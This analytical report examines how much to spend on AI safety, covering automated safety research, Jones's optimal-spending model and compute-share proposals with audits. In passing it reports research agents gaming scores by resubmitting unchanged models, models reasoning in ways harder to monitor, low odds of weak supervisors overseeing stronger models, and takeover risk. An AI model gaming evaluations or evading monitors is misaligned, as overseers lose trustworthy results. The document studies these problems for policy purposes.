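Agents can't search for a fix this way if nobody has a test for the fault. Some faults are too rare or too new to have one. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would slow the search. If each attempt took two days to evaluate, five agents would need two months for 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues expect that safety could improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

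The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitors caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these cases became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about honest mistakes. Many alignment research tasks have no clear right answer, and they argue that automated work on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company would then be confident that a model was safe when it was not.

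Additional safety research could raise risk if it led companies to release more models without making their safety judgments sufficiently more accurate. Suppose a company releases only the models its researchers judge safe, which are 20 of every 100 candidates, and 5% of those judgments are wrong. It then releases one dangerous model per 100 candidates. If automated research lets it approve 60 candidates with the same error rate, it releases three dangerous models. It also releases 57 safe models instead of 19, which may be worth a great deal, but the error rate would have to fall to 1.7% to keep the number of dangerous releases at one.

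### Overseeing a stronger model

The return on safety work also depends on how capable the models are. One proposed way to control very capable systems is scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models this as a contest and rates both sides with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead can expect about ten wins for each loss.

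The study looked at a chain of supervision in which each model that passes inspection supervises a stronger one. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated probability that oversight would succeed was 52% in debates, 14% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10% in a test with backdoors in code and 9% in wargames. The probabilities were lower for stronger systems.

These results come from games and a theoretical model, and they don't give the cost of narrowing the gap. They suggest that a company could spend the same amount on oversight and get less protection as its models improve, so an estimate of the return on safety work could go out of date within a few model generations. Sonnet's success with an only slightly more capable model is weak evidence about what it could do with a much stronger one.

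### Choosing what to work on

More compute lets a company run more safety projects, but someone still has to choose good ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make that choice. They asked ten safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model, then selected 92 pairs in which a researcher strongly preferred one proposal. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

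Only Fable 5 consistently became more accurate with more computing time, going from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. But some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Their judgments depended too much on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

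Researchers found the task difficult too. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They had about six minutes to read each proposal and four more to discuss it. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% figure also comes from pairs chosen because one proposal seemed much better, so it overstates how often experts would agree on a typical pair.

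Models have done much better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 experts eight research problems in AI development. Each participant chose which experiments to run, and the same AI agent wrote everyone's code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

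| | Choosing experiments | Choosing safety proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to try next on a given problem | Which of two projects is better |
| Measure of success | Score on a hidden test | Agreement with a researcher |
| Human comparison | Best expert attempt, with up to 120 hours | Other researchers, with about 10 minutes per proposal |
| Best model | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert | 60%, compared with 77% for researchers |

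The two sets of results are not comparable enough to conclude that AI is better at capabilities research than at safety research. One subject in the experiment benchmark, making models resist adversarial prompts, is itself safety work. The more important difference is that the benchmark's tasks had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance.

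Evidence from other fields is mixed on which research decisions are hardest for AI. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers later published, and found that the models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches.

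Choosing projects more accurately can produce as much useful research as a larger budget. Suppose every pair of proposals contains one useful project and one useless one. A company that picks correctly 60% of the time gets 60 useful projects out of 100, and one that picks correctly 77% of the time gets 77. The first company would have to expand its research by 28% to catch up. It could instead run both projects in every pair, but that would help only if it could tell afterwards which had worked. Chen and colleagues' agents could tell after half an hour of training, but for many safety questions nobody can tell which project worked.

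### Interpretability after years of investment

Estimates of the return can vary widely, as they do for research on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. In 2025 Amodei described the aim as something like an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and thought that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. But AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that years of effort had given little insight into how AI behaves.

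During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case from Anthropic in which a simple method of adjusting a model's internal activity worked better than more complex ones. Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026, and now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

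The earlier money was not necessarily wasted. A complete explanation of a model may be of little use until it is nearly finished, whereas a tool that catches some bad behaviour is useful straight away. Work towards a complete explanation can therefore be expected to show low measured returns for years, whether or not it will eventually succeed, which makes it hard for a funder to know when to stop.

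The need for interpretability has also grown. Companies now look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Tools that read a model's internal activity become more valuable as its written reasoning becomes less informative, even if the tools don't improve.

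### How quickly the field could use more money

A shortage of experienced people would soon limit what a large increase in funding could achieve. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. About 600 applicants for its empirical projects reached the third stage of selection for summer 2026, at least five for every place. Some were presumably not good enough, but there seems to be no general shortage of people who want to do the work. Mentors are harder to add because they are experienced researchers who have to take time from their own projects.

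Safety staff numbers also grow more slowly than computing budgets. One of Google DeepMind's safety teams grew by just under 40% in a year, while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If a company's research budget quadruples and its safety staff grows by 40%, keeping safety's share of the budget constant means spending nearly three times as much per safety researcher. Most of the additional money would have to go to experiments and AI agents, so the return would depend heavily on how well agents do safety research.

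Researchers can't always buy access to the models they need, either. Sonnet's trial needed an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which an outside researcher could not have rented at any price. Work on a model's internal activity also needs access that companies don't give to ordinary customers. Outsiders can study open models, as Chen and colleagues mostly did, but the most capable models may have different faults.

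People who think safety research has too few resources can cite two pieces of evidence. OpenAI repeatedly refused its superalignment team's requests for chips, according to Fortune's sources. And the agents found useful fixes for a few hundred dollars, which suggests that companies have left many other cheap opportunities untried. But the low cost also supports the opposite view, because if a good fix costs so little, lack of money can't be what prevented it, and the shortage must be in knowing what to test.

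Both views are probably right about different kinds of work. Agents can use much more compute now where a good test exists, though with diminishing returns. Without a good test, more compute may produce many results that nobody can evaluate, and building tests is a better use of money. Scoring the proposals for TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or $13,500 at $150 an hour. Spending an hour on each of ten times as many proposals would take 5,400 hours and cost about $800,000. A frontier AI company could easily afford that, but the work would occupy three experienced researchers for a year.

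### Measuring the elasticity

Whoever sets the budget needs to know the percentage by which AI risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Nobody has measured this elasticity, so economists who model the best level of safety spending, such as Charles Jones, have to assume a value for it.

The elasticity of risk with respect to safety spending can be broken into three parts. Suppose 1% more spending produces *a* percent more useful research, 1% more useful research removes *b* percent of measurable faults, and 1% fewer measurable faults lowers risk by *c* percent. The elasticity is then *a* × *b* × *c*.

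Jaffe and Sherburn's results give a rough estimate of *a* for one kind of research. They made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, which raised costs by 53% and made it 1.38 times as efficient with computing time. That implies an *a* of about 0.8, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.8, and the research was mostly on capabilities. Chen and colleagues' results are relevant to *b*, but they come from small models. There is no estimate of *c*, which could matter most. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, doubling safety spending would lower risk by 13% with a *c* of 0.5, but by less than 3% with a *c* of 0.1.

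An experiment could measure *a* and *b* together. The organisers would train 160 models with hidden faults, such as lying about one subject or writing insecure code under rare conditions. They would randomly give teams of agents one, two, four or eight units of budget to find and fix the fault in each model, without saying what it was. An independent group would then measure how often each model still misbehaved. If *F* is that failure rate and *S* is the budget, the organisers would estimate *e* in

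log *F* = constant − *e* log *S*.

If failure rates typically varied by a factor of about 1.6 for reasons unrelated to the budget, 160 models would be enough to estimate *e* to within about 0.1. If one unit were $2,000, roughly the cost of five agents and their chips for 48 hours, the fixes would cost $1.2 million in total. If one unit were instead two weeks of a researcher's time, they would cost about $7 million at $150 an hour and take about 27 researcher-years, so that version would probably have to be smaller.

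Teams should also have to state how confident they are that each model is now safe. This would show whether larger budgets reduce faults or only raise confidence, the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe. Repeating the experiment with more capable models would show whether *e* falls as the models get harder to oversee. A version with newly hired staff should run for at least a year, because new people take time to become productive, as they do at the IRS.

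A company could run a simpler test on its real work by giving a randomly chosen half of its safety teams 50% more compute for six months. It would have to choose the outcome measures in advance and have the results judged by people who don't know which teams got the extra compute.

Neither experiment would measure *c*, because people can only plant faults they have thought of. To learn about other faults, companies could keep copies of old models along with the safety tests they ran on them. When someone discovered a serious fault after release, the company could give new teams different budgets to examine the old copy, without telling them about the fault, and see how much spending it would have taken to find it.

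## Charles Jones's estimate of optimal spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford professor Charles Jones (2025) assumed values for the unmeasured elasticity of AI risk and calculated how much the United States should spend, counting only the risk that AI kills everyone. He concluded that most plausible assumptions justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing that risk, even for people who care only about their own lives. According to Gilson (2026), that would be more than $310 billion a year, about 16 times what Anthropic spends on research and development. But Jones's model appears to leave out most of the cost of the spending, and including it lowers the estimate considerably.

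### Covid-19 and the value of a life

Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If AI is at least as dangerous, spending on a similar scale could be worthwhile. The comparison is only suggestive. Jones acknowledges that 4% may not have been the right amount, and people had better reason to think that staying at home would reduce infections than they have to think that a given AI safety budget would prevent extinction.

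The value of a statistical life is a better starting point. Governments use it to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost, and American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that raises their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they accept $10 million for one expected death. Jones uses $10 million, while the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million.

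At $10 million per life, the average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. But this figure assumes the spending removes the whole risk, and actual spending might remove only a little of it.

### The short calculation

Suppose each person spends *x* dollars on reducing the risk and has *c* dollars left to consume. Let *δ* be the risk of extinction and *L* the value of a life. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety:

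(fall in *δ* from one more dollar) × *L* = 1.

Let *η* be the elasticity of risk with respect to safety spending. One more dollar then lowers *δ* by *ηδ*/*x*, and substituting this gives *x* = *ηδL*. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, then *x*/*c* = *s*/(1 − *s*), and dividing both sides by *c* gives

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *L*/*c*.

Jones sets the elasticity *η* at 0.01 and the risk at 1%. Average consumption was $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and the best share of income to spend is also about 1.8%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum for *η* but has no data to support that value, and the best share is almost proportional to it.

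### The full model

The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. If society spends a share *s* of GDP on safety every year for *T* years, the risk becomes

*δ* = *δ*₀ × [1 − *φ* + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^(*sT*)].

Here *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, and *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness parameter *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, so *sT* is total spending in years of GDP.

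In the baseline case, *δ*₀ is 1%, *φ* and *ξ* are both one-half, and *T* is ten years. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625%. Consumption also becomes more valuable as people give up more of it, which limits how much it is best to spend. Jones reduces the value of a life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption because the average person will have 30 years left to live when the danger arrives, rather than 40, and because he discounts the future at 1% a year.

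| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
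| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The baseline result is much higher than 1.8% mainly because the curve implies an elasticity of 0.275 at the best level of spending, about 27 times the figure in the short calculation.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk between 0% and 2% and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. The best budget jumps abruptly from zero to a large amount as spending becomes more effective. With the other assumptions at their baseline values, it is zero if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk, but 7.2% of GDP if it would eliminate 20%.

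These figures are the same in Jones's January 2025 draft, the March text with the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, and the slides for Jones's August conference talk. Jones's wording became more cautious, from saying in January that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal" to saying by March that it "could be optimal". The abstract of Jones's chapter in an NBER book keeps the claim about 1% of GDP.

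### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

Jones's model appears to include ten years of spending in the reduction in risk, but only one year in the consumption people give up. In the baseline result, spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones also calculates that people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all of the removable risk, yet the recommended budget adds up to 158% over the ten years.

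The error comes from mixing units. The model's period is ten years long, but the value of a life is measured in years of consumption. Using ten-year units for both would divide the value of a life by ten, which has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten. The next table keeps Jones's other baseline assumptions and shows the best budget in each case, as a percentage of GDP a year.

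| Initial risk | Jones's model | With all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 33 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 40 | 15.8 |

With the full cost included, the best budget would be zero in roughly four in five of Jones's simulations, instead of one in three. Neither of the two economists who discussed the paper for the NBER raised this problem in their written comments.

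Even with the correction, safety spending could still be worthwhile at a risk of 1%, because the model counts only the spender's own life, whereas a national programme would also protect people in other countries. Spending 1% of American GDP for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion. On Jones's baseline curve, it would lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points, which is worth about $1.1 trillion if only the 340 million Americans count. If each foreign life also counted for a tenth as much as an American one, the benefit would be about $3.8 trillion, which exceeds the cost.

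The curve may also understate how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk. It includes no unusually cheap ways to reduce the risk, so the first $10 billion does about as much good as the next $10 billion. If a few cheap measures would achieve a lot, some spending is worthwhile even when the risk is low, but the best budget could be far below 1% of GDP.

### From national income to AI budgets

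The short calculation is easier to correct and to convert into dollars. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a 1% risk of losing them all is worth $34 trillion. Multiplying by the elasticity and dividing by ten years gives the best yearly budget:

| Elasticity of risk | Best yearly budget at 1% risk | Best yearly budget at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $3.4 billion | $17 billion |
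| 0.01 | $34 billion | $170 billion |
| 0.1 | $340 billion | $1.7 trillion |

At a 1% risk, Jones's elasticity of 0.01 supports spending about $34 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP. Justifying spending of 1% of GDP would require an elasticity of about 0.09. The August slides describe $100 billion as straightforward to justify, but that would require an elasticity of about 0.03. The elasticity might change as budgets grow.

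Even $34 billion is a large sum for this industry. It is nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill at its recent rate, and at least 20 times the estimated cost of the company's safety compute. AI investment was about 1% of US GDP when Lashkari commented on Jones's paper in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Spending another 1% of GDP on safety would have matched that investment, while $34 billion would have been one dollar for every nine invested in AI. A fixed share of GDP would be a smaller share of AI budgets now, since those budgets have grown much faster than the economy. GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0% before inflation in the second quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026).

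The case for raising safety spending is much stronger than the case for spending 1% of GDP. Suppose the world spends $5 billion a year on overseeing frontier AI. Raising that by 1% for ten years would cost $500 million. With $34 trillion at stake, the increase would be worthwhile even if the elasticity were 0.0015. At $310 billion a year, the same 1% increase would cost $31 billion and require an elasticity about 60 times as high. A budget-setter who trusts Jones's basic approach but not his numbers therefore has good reason to increase spending.

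### AI's benefits and the option of delay

In Jones's model, people can choose how much to spend on safety but not how fast to develop AI. Their income is fixed in advance, so slowing AI has no cost or benefit for them. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development, which makes the two decisions hard to separate.

Jones studied the other decision in a 2024 paper, "The A.I. Dilemma", which the August slides summarise. He supposes that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. The risk that people should accept depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. They should accept a 33% risk of extinction if that value falls slowly (logarithmic utility), but 2% or less if it falls faster, as many economists assume.

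An example shows why the answer falls so far. Suppose a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. A year is now worth 6, and doubling consumption raises this to 6.5. Unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7, so nobody should accept more than a 1-in-7 chance of death to get it, whereas logarithmic utility sets no such limit.

Medical progress changes the result because it saves lives instead of adding to consumption. If AI also halved death rates, Jones finds that even people who gain little from more consumption should accept an extinction risk of about 25%. About 0.9% of Americans die each year, so postponing such an advance by one year would lead to about as many American deaths as raising the risk of extinction by 0.45 percentage points. This comparison overstates the years of life lost to delay, since most of the people who die are old. A one-year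 pause could still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.45 percentage points, for example by giving researchers time to find out whether a model was safe.

"The A.I. Dilemma" considers only two options, developing AI or never developing it. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* adds the possibility of pausing to work on safety, and of economic growth without advanced AI. Such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people who turn AI down would still get richer. Lashkari makes a related point about Jones's spending model, which allows only one decision and no learning. People find out more about the danger as they develop and use AI, so a sensible budget could start small and change with the evidence.

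Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that slowing AI is the only known way to reduce the risk, and that AI is too economically valuable for anyone to slow it. The first claim is too strong, because safety researchers have fixed some faults in existing models without stopping development. But nobody has shown that such fixes would prevent extinction, so someone who agrees with Gans would set the effectiveness of additional safety research close to zero.

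### A smaller bill for specific measures

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures that would reduce the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and ask whether their benefits exceed their costs. The measures would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so an American's risk of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%.

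Shulman and Thornley think the measures would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used for 2021. Even if the government pays all the costs at the start and the benefits arrive ten years later, discounted at 7% a year, the benefits are worth $646 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

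This is weaker support for a large AI safety budget than it may seem. Their detailed costing comes to $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance take at most $10 billion, or $1 billion a year. That yearly sum is less than a third of 1% of what Jones's 1% of GDP would provide. Nearly all the rest is for preventing pandemics. They argue that this part would pay for itself merely by preventing outbreaks like Covid-19, which occur about once a century, but there is no such record of AI disasters.

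The AI measures need to reduce risk only slightly to justify their cost, though. On the most cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one part in 700 of the AI risk that Ord's figures imply for a decade. This low threshold makes a modest programme easier to defend than one that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

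Shulman and Thornley also explain why returns should fall. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, and so would a warning system that halves the chance of catastrophe after an escape. Once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a percentage point. The same would apply to AI if better training made a model less likely to misbehave and better monitoring made misbehaviour less likely to cause a disaster.

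### Valuing extinction

Both cost-benefit cases treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths and leave out future generations, whose loss many philosophers consider the worst part of extinction. Shulman and Thornley do this deliberately, because giving great weight to future people could justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. They calculate that Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit, which is enough by itself to justify the measures.

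Counting future people raises the estimate by an amount that depends on later risks. *High risk, low reward* argues that reducing existential risk is less valuable when the risk is high, because humanity may soon die out anyway. Humanity survives for about 100 more decades on average if the risk is 1% in every decade, but only about four if the risk is 20%. This affects results like Jones's 29.5% more than the selfish estimates, which cover only a few decades of remaining life.

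Governments spend much less on preventing extinction than the value of a statistical life implies. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) looks at American spending on asteroid defence. If the US, with a population of 340 million, spent $3 billion and halved a risk of 2.4 in 100,000 over ten years, it would pay about $0.75 million for each life saved. That is a tenth of the value that Jones's calculation uses for lives lost in ten years. The gap is probably smaller, because about 40% of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city but not the country. Leaving these out raises the figure to about $1.2 million.

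Low spending doesn't prove that people put a low value on survival. In a survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The public may find small probabilities hard to judge. AI risk is harder to judge than asteroid risk because astronomers can track an asteroid and calculate its path.

Countries can also leave the spending to others, because preventing extinction protects everyone, whereas a country that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. Chevalier therefore expects some countries to rely on American safety spending and warns that others might develop AI more aggressively if the US restrained itself. International agreements could raise the optimal level of spending. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the US alone but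 worthwhile if several countries share the cost.

### Doubts about the risk

Jones's 1% is well below the 5% or 10% that the median respondent gave in a survey of more than 2,500 published AI researchers. This difference matters greatly in the corrected model, where the best budget is zero at 1% and 8.3% of GDP at 5%. But the survey is poor evidence for choosing between such close percentages. Lashkari gives several reasons to doubt it, including overconfidence and sensitivity to the wording of questions, and quotes a former president of a leading AI association who thought many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Shulman and Thornley, who use similar estimates, also note that small changes of wording had implausibly large effects on the answers to an earlier survey. In the 2022 survey they cite, the 5% covered both extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment,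 so the figure for extinction alone would be lower.

Uncertainty about the risk isn't necessarily a reason to spend less. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9% should use the average of 5% to set a single budget. Lashkari also mentions people who dislike unknown probabilities and plan for the worst plausible one. Planning that way would raise the best budget further. But if evidence over the next few years could show which figure is right, spending the full amount now may be a mistake, especially on measures that would be just as effective later.

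## Proposals to fix a share of compute for safety

Jones's approach gives a budget for a whole country, and that budget depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured. Other researchers have skipped that calculation and proposed that AI companies devote a share of their own budgets or compute to safety. Most recent proposals aim to slow capability research as well as fund safety, so their figures aren't estimates of how much safety work is worth.

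### The proposed figures

In 2023 and 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a proposal cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). They argued that companies were putting far more into making AI powerful than into making it safe, but they did not base the one-third figure on an estimate of what the money would achieve. OpenAI's 20% pledge from the same period covered only compute it had already secured.

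In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals, set out four options for slowing American AI development in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Under one option, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to run models for customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research and everything else. The 70% share would keep chips away from capability research while letting companies still earn money from them. Lifland and colleagues worked out the proposals in about a week and gave both percentages as examples, which the government would adjust as it measured how fast AI was improving.

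*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and a larger share after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is the midpoint of a claimed range of 20% to 30% for safety's share of a nuclear plant's capital cost, which is weak evidence about the right share of research compute.

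The post also assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index, so another 36 points would multiply it by about 150. By ptd's figures, the worst AI attack so far cost $3 billion to $6 billion. An equivalent attack would then cost roughly $440 billion to $880 billion, comparable to the $700 billion ptd gives for Chernobyl. ptd calls this calculation heavily simplified and says a 25% share would not be enough, but thinks companies might agree to it.

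| Proposal | Rule | Safety per unit of capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and co-authors | At least a third of research budgets for safety and ethical use | At least 0.5 |
| Lifland and colleagues | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | At least 5 |
| Dean and Larsen | At most 15% to 20% of compute for capabilities | 0.55 in their example |
| ptd | 25% of compute for safety, rising later | At least 0.33 |

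Anthropic's figure for one week in July was about 0.06, so every proposal would require a large change. The proposals differ by a factor of 15, mostly because some would shrink capability research and others would leave it largely unchanged.

### A ceiling on capability research

Dean and Larsen's plan, published for the AI Futures Project in November, sets a maximum for capabilities instead of a minimum for safety. In their example, the invented company described earlier has its capability compute cut to 20%, including the customer data it uses for training.

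| Use of compute | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers, where the data feeds into training | 2 | 1 |
| Serving customers, other | 19 | 51 |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The cut frees 46 points of compute, and 32 of them go to customers because the example multiplies the shares for customer service, classifiers and other research by about 2.7 each. A ceiling doesn't require a company to divide the compute this way. A company that gave all 46 points to customers would leave safety research at 4%.

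If all the "other research" is safety work, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%, which is above the third that Bengio and co-authors wanted. But the compute for safety less than triples, and most of the rise in its share comes from the fall in capability research. A rule written as a share of research could therefore raise the percentage much more than it raises the amount of safety work.

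Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% ceiling from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A year is plausible because reducing the share of compute used for capabilities from 66% to 15% divides capability compute by 4.4. If a company's compute doubles every six months, it takes about 13 months to grow by that factor, so its capability compute stays about 13 months behind where it would otherwise be. The 20% ceiling in their example would cause a shorter delay, since the lag would be about 10 months. If compute doubled only once a year, both lags would be twice as long.

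Even so, Dean and Larsen think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy.

### Logging, classifying and auditing compute

All of these rules depend on a reliable account of how a company uses its chips. The AI Futures Project proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, in which a company regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses and an independent auditor checks the report.

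Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the company would first log every job on its chips. For research jobs, it would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. The log would also link each job to any AI agent that started it and to any further jobs it launched, since agents now start much of the work. For customer jobs, the company would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether it later trained on that text.

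The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and other work. It also estimates how much compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects classed as non-capability research. These projects would be sampled at random, weighted toward those that use more compute.

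A sample of 30 catches large errors quickly. If 10% of the compute labelled as non-capability research were really capability work, a single report would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 2%, the chance would be 45% per report but 97% over three months. These figures hold only if readers can recognise capability work from a description and the company has logged all its compute.

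Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI, including plans that never mention compute, needs an audit of both the labels and the chips. For example, requiring companies to monitor their AI agents achieves little if they can turn off the monitoring on uninspected chips.

Companies could misclassify work deliberately, or drift towards convenient labels without intending to deceive. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that California requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel with real liability. Executives would then have a reason to check the figures themselves. As in Gujarat, the results would also depend on who chose and paid the auditor.

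Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not hold up against a company under strong pressure to evade it. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might be using 21%, and the lag would shrink from 13 months to 10. That loss is tolerable for a ceiling on capabilities, but the same error would make a minimum for safety nearly meaningless at a company whose safety research takes only 4% or 6% of its compute.

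### Separating safety from capability work

The labels would be hard to get right even in an honest company. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability work that slows progress when companies do less of it, still works when companies relabel their projects, and is simple enough that experts usually agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three requirements. They propose a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety and outside access to models continues to spread power and knowledge of what the models can do.

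If auditors found the narrower definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for safety work and product development. Companies would then have to fit their safety research under the ceiling along with everything else.

Their preference for counting doubtful cases as capability work already has some of this effect. Suppose a company may use 20% of its compute for capabilities, and a project that makes models both more reliable and more capable would use half of that. Even if the project were the company's most valuable safety work, the company might drop it to keep the compute for other capability research, and choose safety work that is easier to label but less useful.

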